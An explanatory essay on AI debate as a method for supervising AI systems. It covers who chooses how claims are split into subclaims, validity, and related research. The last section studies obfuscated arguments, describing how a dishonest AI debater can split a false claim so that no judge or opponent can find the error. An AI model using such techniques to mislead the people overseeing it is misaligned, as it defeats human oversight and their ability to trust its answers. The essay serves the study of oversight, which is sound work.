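# Who chooses the decomposition in AI debate, and how the choice can be exploited

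## What is a decomposition in AI debate, and which choices does it leave open?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems that may come to know more than the people training them.

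In the debate game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to some limit, before the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Neither is assigned to lie, and both may give the same answer.

Debate rests on the hope that, as Irving and colleagues write, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a system trained long enough to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because its lies keep losing. Irving and colleagues have not proved this claim and treat it as something to test. In their own small test, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and one had to defend a wrong digit. Between them they revealed six pixels to a judge who saw nothing else.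 The judge was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. Unlike arguments in natural language, though, the revealed pixels could not be false.

### Splitting a claim

Many claims are too large for a judge to settle by reading a few statements about them. The debaters can split such a claim into smaller ones, argue about one of those, then split that one, and so on until they reach a claim the judge can check.

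*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pull request, which is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before they are added to a larger body of code. One AI system writes a long and complicated pull request, and a second reviews it. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder responds by tracing the function through that input step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function (code that somebody else wrote and the program uses), saying that the library function does not behave as the coder claims. The coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment, where the code will actually run, has a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge, a person who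 could never have reviewed the whole pull request, can now settle the dispute by looking up the version.

The exchange follows a single path through a much larger structure. The top level is the *claim* that the pull request is correct. The next level has *subclaims*, one for each function and input that matters, and each of those has further subclaims about the steps of the trace. The coder is the *proposer*, who offers and defends the *decomposition*, or split, of a claim into subclaims, and the reviewer is the *opponent*. A decomposition also needs a *combining rule*, which sets how the answers to the subclaims bear on the claim. For the trace, the rule is that every step must be right. Other claims need other rules. If a drug counts as effective when most of the sound studies support it, the rule is a majority vote, and a single bad study need not change the answer.

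*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise definition of a valid split. Let *x* be a claim and L(*x*) its correct answer, 1 for true and 0 for false. A split of *x* consists of subclaims *y*₁, …, *y*_q. The combining rule M takes the claim, the subclaims and a proposed answer *z*ᵢ to each subclaim, and returns an answer to *x*. The split is *valid* if M returns L(*x*) whenever every *z*ᵢ equals L(*y*ᵢ). In other words, correct answers to all the subclaims must produce the correct answer to the claim. The subclaims in a valid split can still be false or hard to answer.

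Repeated splitting produces a *decomposition tree*. Its *width* q is the number of subclaims under each claim, and its *depth* d is the number of levels of splitting. The subclaims at the bottom, which the judge checks directly, are the *leaves*. A full tree has q^d leaves, so a tree of width 10 and depth 3 has 1,000. For a computation with T steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a tree of width 2, in which the claim that the whole computation is right splits into the claims that its first half and its second half are right, and so on down to single steps. With 1,024 steps, the tree has depth 10. Checking everything would mean checking 1,024 leaves, but in a debate one half is chosen at each of the ten levels, so the judge checks only one leaf.

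Checking one leaf can give the judge evidence about the other 1,023 because the opponent chose that leaf while looking for a flaw. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained this to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP by imagining that one debater has the tree in its head while the other walks down it in search of a flawed leaf. If the second debater does its best and still ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the whole tree. This inference depends on the second debater's skill. If the reviewer in the pull-request example had picked steps carelessly, a correct library version would have given the judge almost no evidence about the rest of the code.

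### Four choices that people run together

"Who chooses the decomposition?" can mean several things, because a debate that proceeds by splitting needs answers to four separate questions.

**Who proposes the subclaims?** In most formal protocols, one debater proposes the subclaims. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes rules from 2019 experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in which both debaters do. They simultaneously give two to four claims each to support their positions, and the whole argument has to fit in 250 characters. A person could also propose the decomposition, as in amplification, a related scheme that Irving and colleagues compare with debate. In amplification, a human breaks the question into subquestions and a model learns to imitate how the human does it.

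Li and colleagues have all parties agree, before the debate starts, on the rule for combining the answers to the subclaims. The rule takes the subclaims as input along with the answers, so it can require a majority for one split and unanimity for another. It can also reject a split outright, in which case the proposer loses. Whoever writes the rule can therefore veto subclaims that someone else proposes. The human debates of Barnes and colleagues had no such written rule. A debater made claims and implied that together they established the conclusion, and the opponent could object to a particular claim or to the structure of the argument.

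Debate protocols differ in who picks the subclaim to pursue. The reviewer picked it in the pull-request example, and the opponent usually does. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the opponent only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the proposer picks one whose estimate it thinks is wrong. Li and colleagues have the opponent draw a subclaim at random, with probabilities it computes from the combining rule and the proposer's answers. Barnes and colleagues didn't settle who should pick, and in their tests they let the dishonest debater do it to avoid making the method look better than it is.

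One choice left open is who decides when to stop splitting. Irving and colleagues say the debate should end when a debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. They don't let the judge end it on feeling able to decide, because the judge may feel sure too early. In their example, two debaters discuss where the judge should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge may already feel sure. The first debater then says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge may now feel sure of Alaska. But an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Li and colleagues instead fix the depth beforehand. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano require a debater who wants another round to give up a small part of its score, and the debate ends when neither debater will do so. They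 added this penalty because a dishonest debater could otherwise ask the same question over and over and never let the debate reach a claim the judge understood.

The subclaims, the combining rule and the stopping point determine the tree. Picking which subclaim to pursue doesn't change the tree, only which part of it the judge sees. So asking who chooses the decomposition means asking who proposes the subclaims, who sets the combining rule and who decides where to stop. A bad choice on any of these does less damage when the debaters are good at picking which subclaim to pursue.

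### What the 2018 result showed

The theoretical case for debate began with a theorem by Irving and colleagues, who replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, this judge can answer only the questions it can compute itself. If one debater may make one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. If a second debater may reply, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there a statement that survives every possible reply?", and each additional turn allows questions with one more layer of replies. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length and both debaters play optimally, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems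 that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, however long the computation takes.

One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. The proposer gives a total and also the number in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and after about n rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test that one number at the end. For n = 200, there are 2²⁰⁰ candidates, but the debate takes only about 200 rounds.

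The judge can have even less to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, the proposer writes down the value of every gate in a circuit (a computation laid out as simple logical operations), and the opponent names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's location and three further bits, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. They show that for the problems debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

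This assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. "Optimal play" means that a debater with a winning move always finds it, but finding a winning move can be far harder than judging it. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent more or less has to count the primes itself to know which half-count is false. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ when n is 200, which is too many for any computer. An honest proposer has to do the same work, but a dishonest one can make up numbers that sum correctly. More generally, Li and colleagues state that finding the flawed subclaim may take much more computation than producing the split did. This difference does not matter if both debaters can solve anything in PSPACE, but real debaters cannot, so a proposer may produce errors that neither side can locate.

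Irving and colleagues said at the time that the theorem was an analogy and that they did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later wrote that they had hoped for something in between, where debaters of ordinary power could find their way through enormous arguments using clever enough internal representations, but that this hope now looked too optimistic. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that proving a winning strategy exists does not show that training will find it. They also think it unlikely that any physical computer, however advanced, will solve the worst cases of PSPACE-hard problems. I think the theorem settles only one important point, that a weak judge is not by itself an obstacle. It gives no assurance about what happens when debaters of limited power choose the splits.

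### Completeness and soundness

Researchers judge a debate protocol by two properties. *Completeness* means that a proposer with a correct answer can win by honest play, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that an honest opponent can beat a proposer with a wrong answer, whatever the proposer does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states both as probabilities, since the debaters or the judge may act partly at random. The judge must accept a true claim with probability at least c against every opponent, and a false claim with probability at most s against every proposer. The paper requires c to be above one half and s below it, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. Its definition also limits how long honest debaters may compute, but not dishonest ones. The 2018 model had no such limit on either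 side.

Either property is easy to get alone. A judge could avoid approving faulty code by rejecting every pull request, or avoid rejecting good code by approving every one. A way of choosing the split can fail in the same two directions, and measures that help with one tend to hurt the other. If the coder may split its claim however it likes, an honest coder can look for the split that makes its case easiest to check, which is good for completeness, but a dishonest coder can look for the split that best hides the bug. Requiring exactly one subclaim per function leaves less room for tricks, but a correct program may then lose if its correctness depends on how the functions work together, because no list of claims about single functions would establish it.

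Choosing when to stop splitting raises the same problem. If splitting stops too early, the leaf may be too complicated for the judge, who can then reject a true claim as easily as accept a false one. Some protocols deliberately give up part of one guarantee, either that true claims are accepted or that false ones are rejected. Prover-estimator debate penalises fragile splits, in which small errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that when every split the proposer can find is fragile, their protocol rejects the argument even if the claim is true and both debaters know it.

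## Does a claim have one correct split into subclaims?

Some claims about computations come close to having a *canonical split*, meaning one correct split that the claim itself determines. Most other claims have several valid splits, so the proposer can choose among them and may be able to exploit that choice.

### Three splits of one safety claim

Take the claim that a drug is safe for patients over 65. Suppose "safe" means that the drug seriously harms at most 10 in every 1,000 such patients within a year. A proposer could split this claim by organ system, by clinical trial or by biological mechanism.

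| Split by | Example of a subclaim | Combining rule | What the judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ system | The drug seriously harms the liver in at most 1 in 1,000 patients | All must hold | How to tell drug damage from the ordinary illnesses of old age |
| Clinical trial | Trial 4 was sound and found at most 10 serious harms per 1,000 patients over 65 | Most must hold | How to tell a sound trial from a poor one |
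| Biological mechanism | Ageing kidneys still clear the drug before it reaches a harmful level | All must hold | How the body absorbs, uses and removes drugs |

The organ split is valid only if the limits for the organ groups sum to no more than the overall limit of 10 harmed patients per 1,000. If the proposer divides the body into five groups and sets a limit of 10 per 1,000 for each, every subclaim could be true while the drug harmed 40 patients in 1,000. The proposer can avoid this by setting limits that sum to 10, such as 4 for the heart and circulation, 2 for the kidneys, 2 for the brain, 1 for the liver and 1 for everything else. It also has to count each patient only once, under the organ that the drug harmed first. If the drug then harms more than 10 in 1,000, at least one count must exceed its limit, and "all must hold" gives the right answer. But these limits also reject some safe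 drugs. A drug that harmed the heart in 5 patients per 1,000 and caused no other harm would be safe, yet it would fail the first limit.

The trial split depends on who took part in the trials. If all of them excluded people with failing kidneys, every trial could be sound and reassuring while the drug remained dangerous to many people who will take it. The proposer can add a subclaim that the trial patients resemble the future patients, and change the rule to require this subclaim as well as most of the others. The mechanism split fails if the proposer overlooks one way the drug does harm.

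A proposer can make any of the three splits valid with enough care, but they suit different judges. A statistician could probably settle a dispute about trial 4 but might have to take a debater's word about how kidneys clear a drug. A proposer who knows the judge's background can choose the split with this in mind.

### Halving the record of a computation

Computations offer the best case for a canonical split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *transcript* of a program that runs for T steps as the string of T bits it writes, one at each step. Repeatedly halving the transcript gives the tree of width 2 described earlier, with one step at each leaf. A subclaim *k* levels above the leaves covers 2^k consecutive steps and is true exactly when both of its halves are true. This rule applies throughout the tree, and the split is valid whatever the program computes, so nobody has to decide which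 considerations are relevant or whether the list of them is complete.

Someone has to choose whether to cut the transcript into halves or thirds, but either cut is valid, and a rule can fix the choice beforehand. The choice of program matters much more, because different programs can settle the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss two ways to test whether a number is prime. One is to search ranges of smaller numbers for a factor. The other is the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor.

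Both methods can show that 97 is prime. A search program divides 97 by every number from 2 to 9, which is enough because any number below 100 that is not prime has a factor below 10. Halving its transcript gives the subclaims that 97 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. One leaf is that dividing 97 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6. A Miller–Rabin program computes 2³ = 8 and then squares repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 97 each time. This gives 8, 64, 22 and 96. The number passes the test because the sequence reaches 96, one less than 97, and for numbers this small a pass proves that the number is prime. Halving this transcript gives the subclaims that the first two values are correct and that the last two are correct.

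The two trees support the same conclusion but share no subclaims. A judge can check a leaf of either tree with simple arithmetic. But to accept the Miller–Rabin transcript as an answer, the judge must also trust a theorem about what passing the test means. So the transcript is canonical only after someone chooses a program. In the problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues study, the program checks a proof of the answer, so the transcript also depends on which proof the program receives.

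For the drug, somebody would first have to write the program. A program that reads each trial report, discards the unsound trials and counts the rest would produce the split by trial, and one that simulates the ageing body would produce the split by mechanism. In debate protocols that start from a fixed transcript, whoever picks the program largely decides the split, which a proposer would otherwise choose.

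### Frege and Dummett on dividing a thought

Philosophers have disputed a similar question about the meaning of sentences. The logician Gottlob Frege wrote in 1892 that one thought can be split up in several ways. "Hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide" can be a statement about hydrogen, that it is lighter than carbon dioxide, or about carbon dioxide, that hydrogen is lighter than it.

The philosopher and Frege scholar Michael Dummett distinguished *analysis* from *decomposition*. Analysis finds the parts that a person must grasp to understand a thought, and he held that each thought has only one analysis. Decomposition brings out a pattern in the thought that makes some inference visible, and a thought can have many decompositions. For example, from "hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide", we can infer that something is lighter than carbon dioxide by treating "hydrogen" as the replaceable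 part, or that hydrogen is lighter than something by replacing "carbon dioxide" instead.

Subclaims are less like the parts that Dummett's analysis finds than like the results of decomposition, which people choose according to what they want to prove. Analysis would give every claim a canonical split, which the rules of debate could require. But it would split the drug claim into the meanings of words such as "drug", "safe" and "over 65", and a judge can't check a meaning, because it is neither true nor false. The comparison with decomposition is also imperfect, because a clinical trial is evidence for the drug claim and not part of its meaning.

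Dummett's distinction is also disputed. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "carbon dioxide is heavier than hydrogen" seems to have the same content as "hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide". "Heavier than" and "lighter than" are different relations, so even the supposedly ultimate parts seem to have alternatives. The entry calls the issue controversial because it depends on when two sentences have the same content. Bice (2023) argues in *The Decomposition of Thought* that Frege himself did not believe in a unique division, and that the several divisions of one thought will often have different logical forms. *Decomposition and Analysis in Frege's Grundgesetze* (1996) defends Dummett by showing how a thought with one fixed inner structure can still have several decompositions.

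A debate designer gains little whether Bice or Dummett's defender is right. On Bice's view, there is no unique structure to appeal to, and the unique structure that Dummett's defender argues for doesn't select a single decomposition.

### How far people agree when they map arguments

Evidence on how people divide real arguments comes from *argument annotation*. Annotators mark the parts of a text that make up its argument, such as claims and premises, and then link them to show which parts support or attack others. These links are roughly like a combining rule in debate, since they show how the parts bear on the conclusion. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with statistics such as kappa and alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The studies use different versions of these statistics, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

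Annotators usually agree more on where the segments of an argument begin and end than on how those segments relate. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) reports agreement of 0.95 on segment boundaries but 0.68 on relations in 226 Chinese argumentative essays. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) reports 0.81 for segments and 0.58 for relations among three annotators, though the lower figure partly reflects earlier disagreement about the segments. *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads* (2018) found initial agreement of only 0.42 on relations within a post in online discussion threads, which are less orderly than essays. Its annotators were less likely to agree where one premise supported another, and a decomposition tree consists largely of chains of such premises.

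The pattern has exceptions. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) surveys earlier work, including a study with agreement of 0.72 on segments and 0.81 on relations. *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020) reports that annotators of German peer reviews were less precise about where a segment begins and ends than about whether it is a claim or a premise. Agreement also depends on the kind of link. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) reports that annotators agree more on attacks than on support, and a proposer's split consists of support links.

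Agreement falls further when annotators have to explain a link. In *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures* (2017), two annotators received pairs of segments whose relation was already known and picked the pattern of reasoning behind it. They chose the same pattern in 125 of 270 cases (46.3%). In one argument about the death penalty, one annotator took the thing at stake to be innocent people, which is good, while the other took it to be the conviction of innocent people, which is bad. Each accepted the other's reading in this case, but overall each accepted fewer than four in ten of the other's answers that they reviewed.

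All these annotators worked on finished texts, whose writers had already decided what to argue and in what order. A debater who starts from a bare claim has to make those decisions too, so two debaters splitting the same claim would probably agree less than the annotators did.

### How the splitting method changes the result

Automatic fact-checking is closer to debate because the software has to produce the subclaims itself. A common method splits a text into short statements, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports as the text's factuality score.

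In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used different methods to split the same texts, which were biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. Depending on the method, the average number of subclaims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average factuality score from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of the spread in scores comes from one method, which relied on a grammatical parser. Without it, the scores range only from 33.0% to 35.3%. Only 86% of the subclaims it produced followed from the original sentence. For example, it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil." The methods that produced the fewest and the most subclaims both gave an average score of 33.0%, so very different splits can give the same average.

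The comparison between language models was less robust. GPT-4's biographies scored highest of the twelve with every method except the parser, which put them third, behind ChatGPT's and those of Alpaca 65B, a much weaker model. If two debaters had been arguing over which model was most accurate, a bad splitting method could have decided the winner.

The method that produced the most subclaims drew on Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact as a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) adopts a similar definition but calls the meaning of "atomic" contentious. In practice, such a definition still allows many ways to split ordinary language. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for dividing German administrative documents into atomic facts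 and revised them several times. Agreement remained highly variable between people, between models, and between people and models. They disagreed especially about how finely to divide conditions and sentences joined by "and". For example, Schmidt and colleagues ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall."

More recent methods still differ. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) ran three of them with the same language model. On biographies, the methods extracted similar numbers of facts, between 3,253 and 3,567. On 200 longer answers about subjects such as psychology and virology, one extracted 5,198 and the others 10,032 and 10,686. Biographies are mostly names, dates and jobs, which divide easily. The claims people would want AI systems to debate are more like the longer answers.

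Some variation between splits does little damage. *VetScore* (2026) describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, whose developers inspected 120 splits and found problems in 11. When they corrected those splits and reran the checks, the affected scores changed by only 0.07 on average. This suggests that small slips within one method, such as an unexplained pronoun, have little effect on scores, but it doesn't show that a different method would have given the same scores.

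A fixed template can do worse than leaving the split open. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had language models split each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, then look for evidence on each part. Compared with judging the claim whole, this lowered accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, in the worst case from 88.7% to 61.1%. Rechecking the evidence against the whole claim raised accuracy in that case to 78.7%. One cause of such errors is that documents describing different events can each support a different part of the claim. One report might confirm the person and another the date, even though the person didn't do the claimed act on that date.

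### Validity

In practice, checks on splits often test for less than validity. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 subclaims with their source texts and found that only one misstated its source, so this check does little to narrow the choice of split. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds a measure of completeness, the estimated probability that the subclaims together support the original claim. It can catch a split that drops something important.

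A split can keep every word of a claim and still be invalid, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. The sentence is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." One method splits it into separate statements, the first of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million. The population is larger if the overseas departments are counted, so a judge could reasonably reject this statement even though the original sentence is true. The true claim would then lose under the "all must hold" rule. The same would happen to the drug claim if a proposer made "the drug is safe" one subclaim and "the patients are over 65" another.

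Whether a split is valid depends on the rule for combining the answers as well as on the subclaims. *CREDENCE* (2026) discusses a medical claim with three parts. When a model judged the claim whole, strong evidence for two parts hid the error in the third. Judging the parts separately exposed it. But *CREDENCE* combines the answers by majority, and in general a majority rule will accept a claim with two true parts and one false one. If a claim needs all its parts to be true, the split is valid only under a rule that requires every part to hold.

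Validity rules out splits like these but leaves an unlimited number of others, since a proposer can reword a valid split, divide it further or pad it with trivial truths. Validity is also hard to verify, because a valid split is defined as one that gives the right answer to the claim, and the judge doesn't know the right answer. For a transcript, the judge can establish validity from the structure alone, but for the drug, the debaters may also have to argue about whether the list of organs or mechanisms is complete.

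### Whether the debaters can answer the subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize this test. A decomposition passes if a single strategy available to the debaters correctly answers the claim and every subclaim in the tree. The strategy may fail on a small fraction γ of questions.

This requirement narrows the choice of how to split a claim that a number is prime. Suppose the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. The claim can be validly split into claims that the number has no factor in each of several ranges, but nobody knows an efficient way to tell which of those claims is false, so this split fails the requirement. Splitting the claim into the steps of the Miller–Rabin test meets it, because those steps are easy to compute for the same number.

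For the drug, the answer depends on how much evidence there is. If 300 patients over 65 take the drug and none suffers serious harm, a statistician can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm is at most 10 in 1,000, which is enough for the whole claim. The liver subclaim sets a limit of 1 in 1,000, and reaching the same confidence about it would take about 3,000 patients without a single case. This split produces a subclaim that is harder to settle than the original claim.

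*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports experiments in which the effect of splitting a claim depended on the evidence supplied with each subclaim. On one dataset, splitting claims raised the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) by 0.06 when each subclaim came with its own evidence. It made almost no difference when the evidence for the whole claim was repeated under every subclaim. On another dataset, adding subclaims without their own evidence lowered the score by 0.07.

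This test is usually stricter than validity, but its result depends on who is debating and what they know. A split by mechanism might fail the test with today's pharmacology but pass in ten years. The best split may also depend on who checks the subclaims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a system to decide whether to split each subclaim further, using a reward from the model that checks the results.

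### Whether the examined subclaim is representative

A debate usually ends with the judge checking one leaf. Even if a split is valid and its subclaims are easy to judge, that leaf may reveal almost nothing about the rest of the argument.

The chance that a randomly picked subclaim exposes a false claim depends partly on the combining rule. Suppose a drug is unsafe and "most must hold" is a valid rule for its nine trials. At least five of the nine subclaims must then be false, so a random pick has at least a 5/9 chance of finding a false one. In the organ split, an unsafe drug may exceed only one of the five limits, and a random pick then has a 1/5 chance of finding it. In a transcript of 1,024 steps with one wrong step, the chance is 1/1,024. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that an opponent who picks at random may need about q^d debates to catch one flaw in a tree of width q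 and depth d.

Subclaims also differ in importance. A mistake about a trial with 12,000 patients matters more than one about a trial with 80, but a simple count of errors gives both the same weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes measures of factuality that are sensitive to errors in important subclaims.

If nobody can search well for errors, this test favours splits in which a false claim makes many subclaims false, so it favours the trial split over the organ split. If the opponent can reliably find the one limit that the drug exceeds, the organ split works just as well. The debate's designers therefore can't use the test to rank splits until they know how good the opponent will be. Given enough patients and a capable opponent, the trial split and the organ split can both pass all three tests, and somebody still has to choose between them.

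## How can a debater split a false claim so that nobody can find the error?

A proposer who defends a false claim with a valid split has to include at least one false subclaim, and debate relies on the opponent to find it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how the proposer can prevent this by choosing a split in which nobody, including the proposer, knows where the error is. The result is an *obfuscated argument*, which both debaters know is wrong somewhere but neither can feasibly correct. Li and colleagues still call such arguments a major obstacle in the theory of debate.

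Irving and others had raised the basic worry years before, and Barnes and colleagues discussed a "long computation problem" in their report on the 2019 experiments. Barnes and Christiano added that in debates between people in ordinary language, a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose, and that the result was hard to tell apart from honest play.

### Hiding a factor

The earlier split of a primality claim into ranges of possible factors is a simple example. Suppose a 600-digit number N is the product of two different 300-digit primes. The proposer claims that N is prime, although both debaters know from the Miller–Rabin test that it isn't.

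If N were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. So the proposer divides this range into q = 10 intervals and claims that N has no factor in any of them. Nine of these subclaims are true, and one is false because the smaller prime factor of N lies in that interval. The opponent picks an interval, the proposer divides it into ten again, and after about 300 rounds the interval contains a single number. The judge divides N by that number and checks for a remainder.

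An opponent who guesses in every round has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of ending at the factor. Otherwise, the division leaves a remainder and the proposer's last claim is true. An opponent who could reliably pick the right interval would find the factor, so picking well is as hard as factoring N. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently. The proposer does almost no work, because it can list ten intervals without knowing anything about the factors.

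Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of this kind, and split its possible factors into only two ranges, below and above some number X. The proposer chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to be in either range. The honest debater argues that a primality test shows the number is composite and that a proof shows the test is correct. The proof's two steps are that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The honest debater can say that one of the two ranges must contain a factor, though it doesn't know which. But the dishonest debater can likewise claim that one of the proof's two steps must be wrong without knowing which.

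Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. The proof is fairly short, and Barnes told Filan (2021) that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than finding the factors. A judge who understands this can treat the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake as evidence that the proof is correct. The trick is more dangerous when the true argument is also long.

### Two arguments that look alike to the judge

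Barnes and Christiano describe when an obfuscated argument becomes hard to tell from an honest one. In the obfuscated case, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The argument is invalid because of a few flawed steps, and it is too large for a simple search to find them. An honest opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

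In the honest case, both debaters know that the conclusion is right. But the argument is too large to search, and it is conjunctive, meaning that its many steps must all hold, so a few flaws would invalidate it. A dishonest opponent claims that such flaws exist but says it can't locate them.

For the split to hide the error, the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw in the true argument if there were one. The opponent might not in fact have found it, or the honest debater might not know whether it would have. The honest debater might also know, but for a reason it can't convey in a debate, such as an intuition from having seen many similar cases.

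In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it, and another who says the chance is too high. Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose each argument has 1,024 leaves, all true in the honest argument and all but one true in the obfuscated one. A random leaf of the obfuscated argument then passes 1,023 times in 1,024. A judge who starts out thinking the two equally likely and sees one leaf pass should raise the chance that the argument is honest from 50% to 50.02%. The judge would have to check 512 leaves to have an even chance of finding the false one.

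Changing the rule for unresolved debates doesn't solve this. In the 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw. Under that rule, obfuscated arguments win and the debate loses soundness. If the judge instead rejects any large argument that the opponent says is flawed somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat every large true argument by claiming it has a flaw, and the debate loses completeness.

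The small payment that Barnes and Christiano charge for choosing where the debate goes next can work against the honest debater. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater pays for several rounds, reaches the flaw and wins back what it spent, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument finds no flaw and loses its payments. This depends on the debaters knowing which mistakes are real. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument pays in each round and almost always ends at a true leaf, so it loses its payments too.

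### Building a tree with one false leaf

The factoring example depends on a famous hard problem. Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim F, if there are enough statements whose truth neither debater knows.

To argue for a false claim F, the proposer picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and offers two subclaims, A and A ⇒ F. The second means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. Together the subclaims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one subclaim is false, which is A ⇒ F if A is true and A itself if not. The opponent knows that one of them is false but can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

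If the opponent challenges A, the proposer picks another uncertain statement B and splits A into two leaves:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If the opponent challenges A ⇒ F, the proposer does the same with a statement C:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair implies the subclaim above it. There are four cases to check.

| Case | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
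| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

In the first row, A is true, so (1.1) and (1.2) both have true conclusions and are true whatever B is. A ⇒ F is false, because A is true and F is false. (2.1) is therefore false, because its premise is true and its conclusion is false. (2.2) is true because its premise, (2.1), is false. The other rows work the same way, with exactly one false leaf in each. If A, B and C are independent and each 50% likely to be true, every leaf has a 1/4 chance of being the false one.

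The proposer can repeatedly replace any subclaim X with D ⇒ X and (D ⇒ X) ⇒ X, where D is a new uncertain statement each time. If X is true, both replacements are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on D. Splitting every subclaim this way doubles the number of leaves at each level, but a false original claim still produces only one false leaf. After k levels, checking one leaf at random has a 1 in 2^k chance of finding the false one, or 1 in 1,024 at ten levels and about 1 in a million at twenty.

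The formulas use B ⇒ A where a simpler split would use B, so that true subclaims never produce false leaves. If a proposer defended A with just B and B ⇒ A, and A were true but B false, there would be a false leaf under a true subclaim, giving the opponent a second error to find.

With this construction, a proposer can spread one error very thinly without knowing where it is. But the judge may not be able to check the leaves, which get longer as the tree gets deeper. At ten levels, the longest one contains 1,535 letters. The judge would also need to know whether statements such as A and B are true, which even the debaters don't know.

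For real debates, Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe. The proposer looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. Suppose a drug is unsafe for patients over 65 and the proposer must argue that it is safe. It could argue that ageing kidneys still clear the drug in time, and that if they do, the drug is safe. One of these claims must be false, because either the kidneys don't clear the drug in time, or they do and it harms patients in some other way. An opponent who knows from overall death rates that the drug is unsafe may have no idea which claim is false.

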